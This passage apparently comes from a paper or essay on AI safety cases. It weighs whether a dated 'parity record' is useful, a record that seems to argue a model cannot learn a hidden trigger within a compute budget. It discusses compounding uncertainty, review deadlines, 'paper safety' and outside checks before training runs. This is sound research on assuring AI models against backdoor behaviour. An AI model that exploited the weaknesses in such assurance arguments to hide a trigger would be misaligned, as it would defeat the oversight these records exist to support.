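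Uncertainty also adds up across the parts of an argument. Barrett and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, and they doubted that anyone could achieve this. The parity record also depends on seven things: a random secret, coin-flip features, random starting weights, fresh examples, suitable batches, no written steps and a complete budget tally. If the owner were 95% sure of each and they were independent, there would be only about a 70% chance that all seven hold, and about a 30% chance that at least one fails, in which case the date may mean nothing.

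The objection is therefore right that the date gives little information about how likely the claim is to be true. The record should give the owner's confidence in each condition separately, so nobody mistakes a distant review date for strong evidence. It should also show the range of dates, from June 2027 to spring 2031, depending on the growth rate and the acceptable risk.

But the date only has to make somebody review the argument while there is still time to replace it. Leaving out the date keeps the uncertainty and lets people use the argument indefinitely, which is a less cautious assumption than any date in that range. A review that comes a year too late is also worse than one that comes a year too early, because the developer may release a model without the assurance it thought it had, rather than just lose some staff time.

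Working out the numbers can also improve the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it hard to produce credible probabilities but concluded that trying to do so improves safety cases. To calculate a date for the parity record, the developer has to choose an acceptable risk, find the constant in the bound and decide who can delay a training run. A developer who wrote only that learning the trigger is "computationally infeasible" could skip all three.

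People may still treat the date as a guarantee until it arrives. Feakins and colleagues call a safety case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety", and a record with a neat table and a distant date could easily become paper safety too. Writing "at the latest" beside the date helps a little. A stronger protection is to have someone outside the team check the training conditions before every large run, with the authority to withdraw the claim that day.
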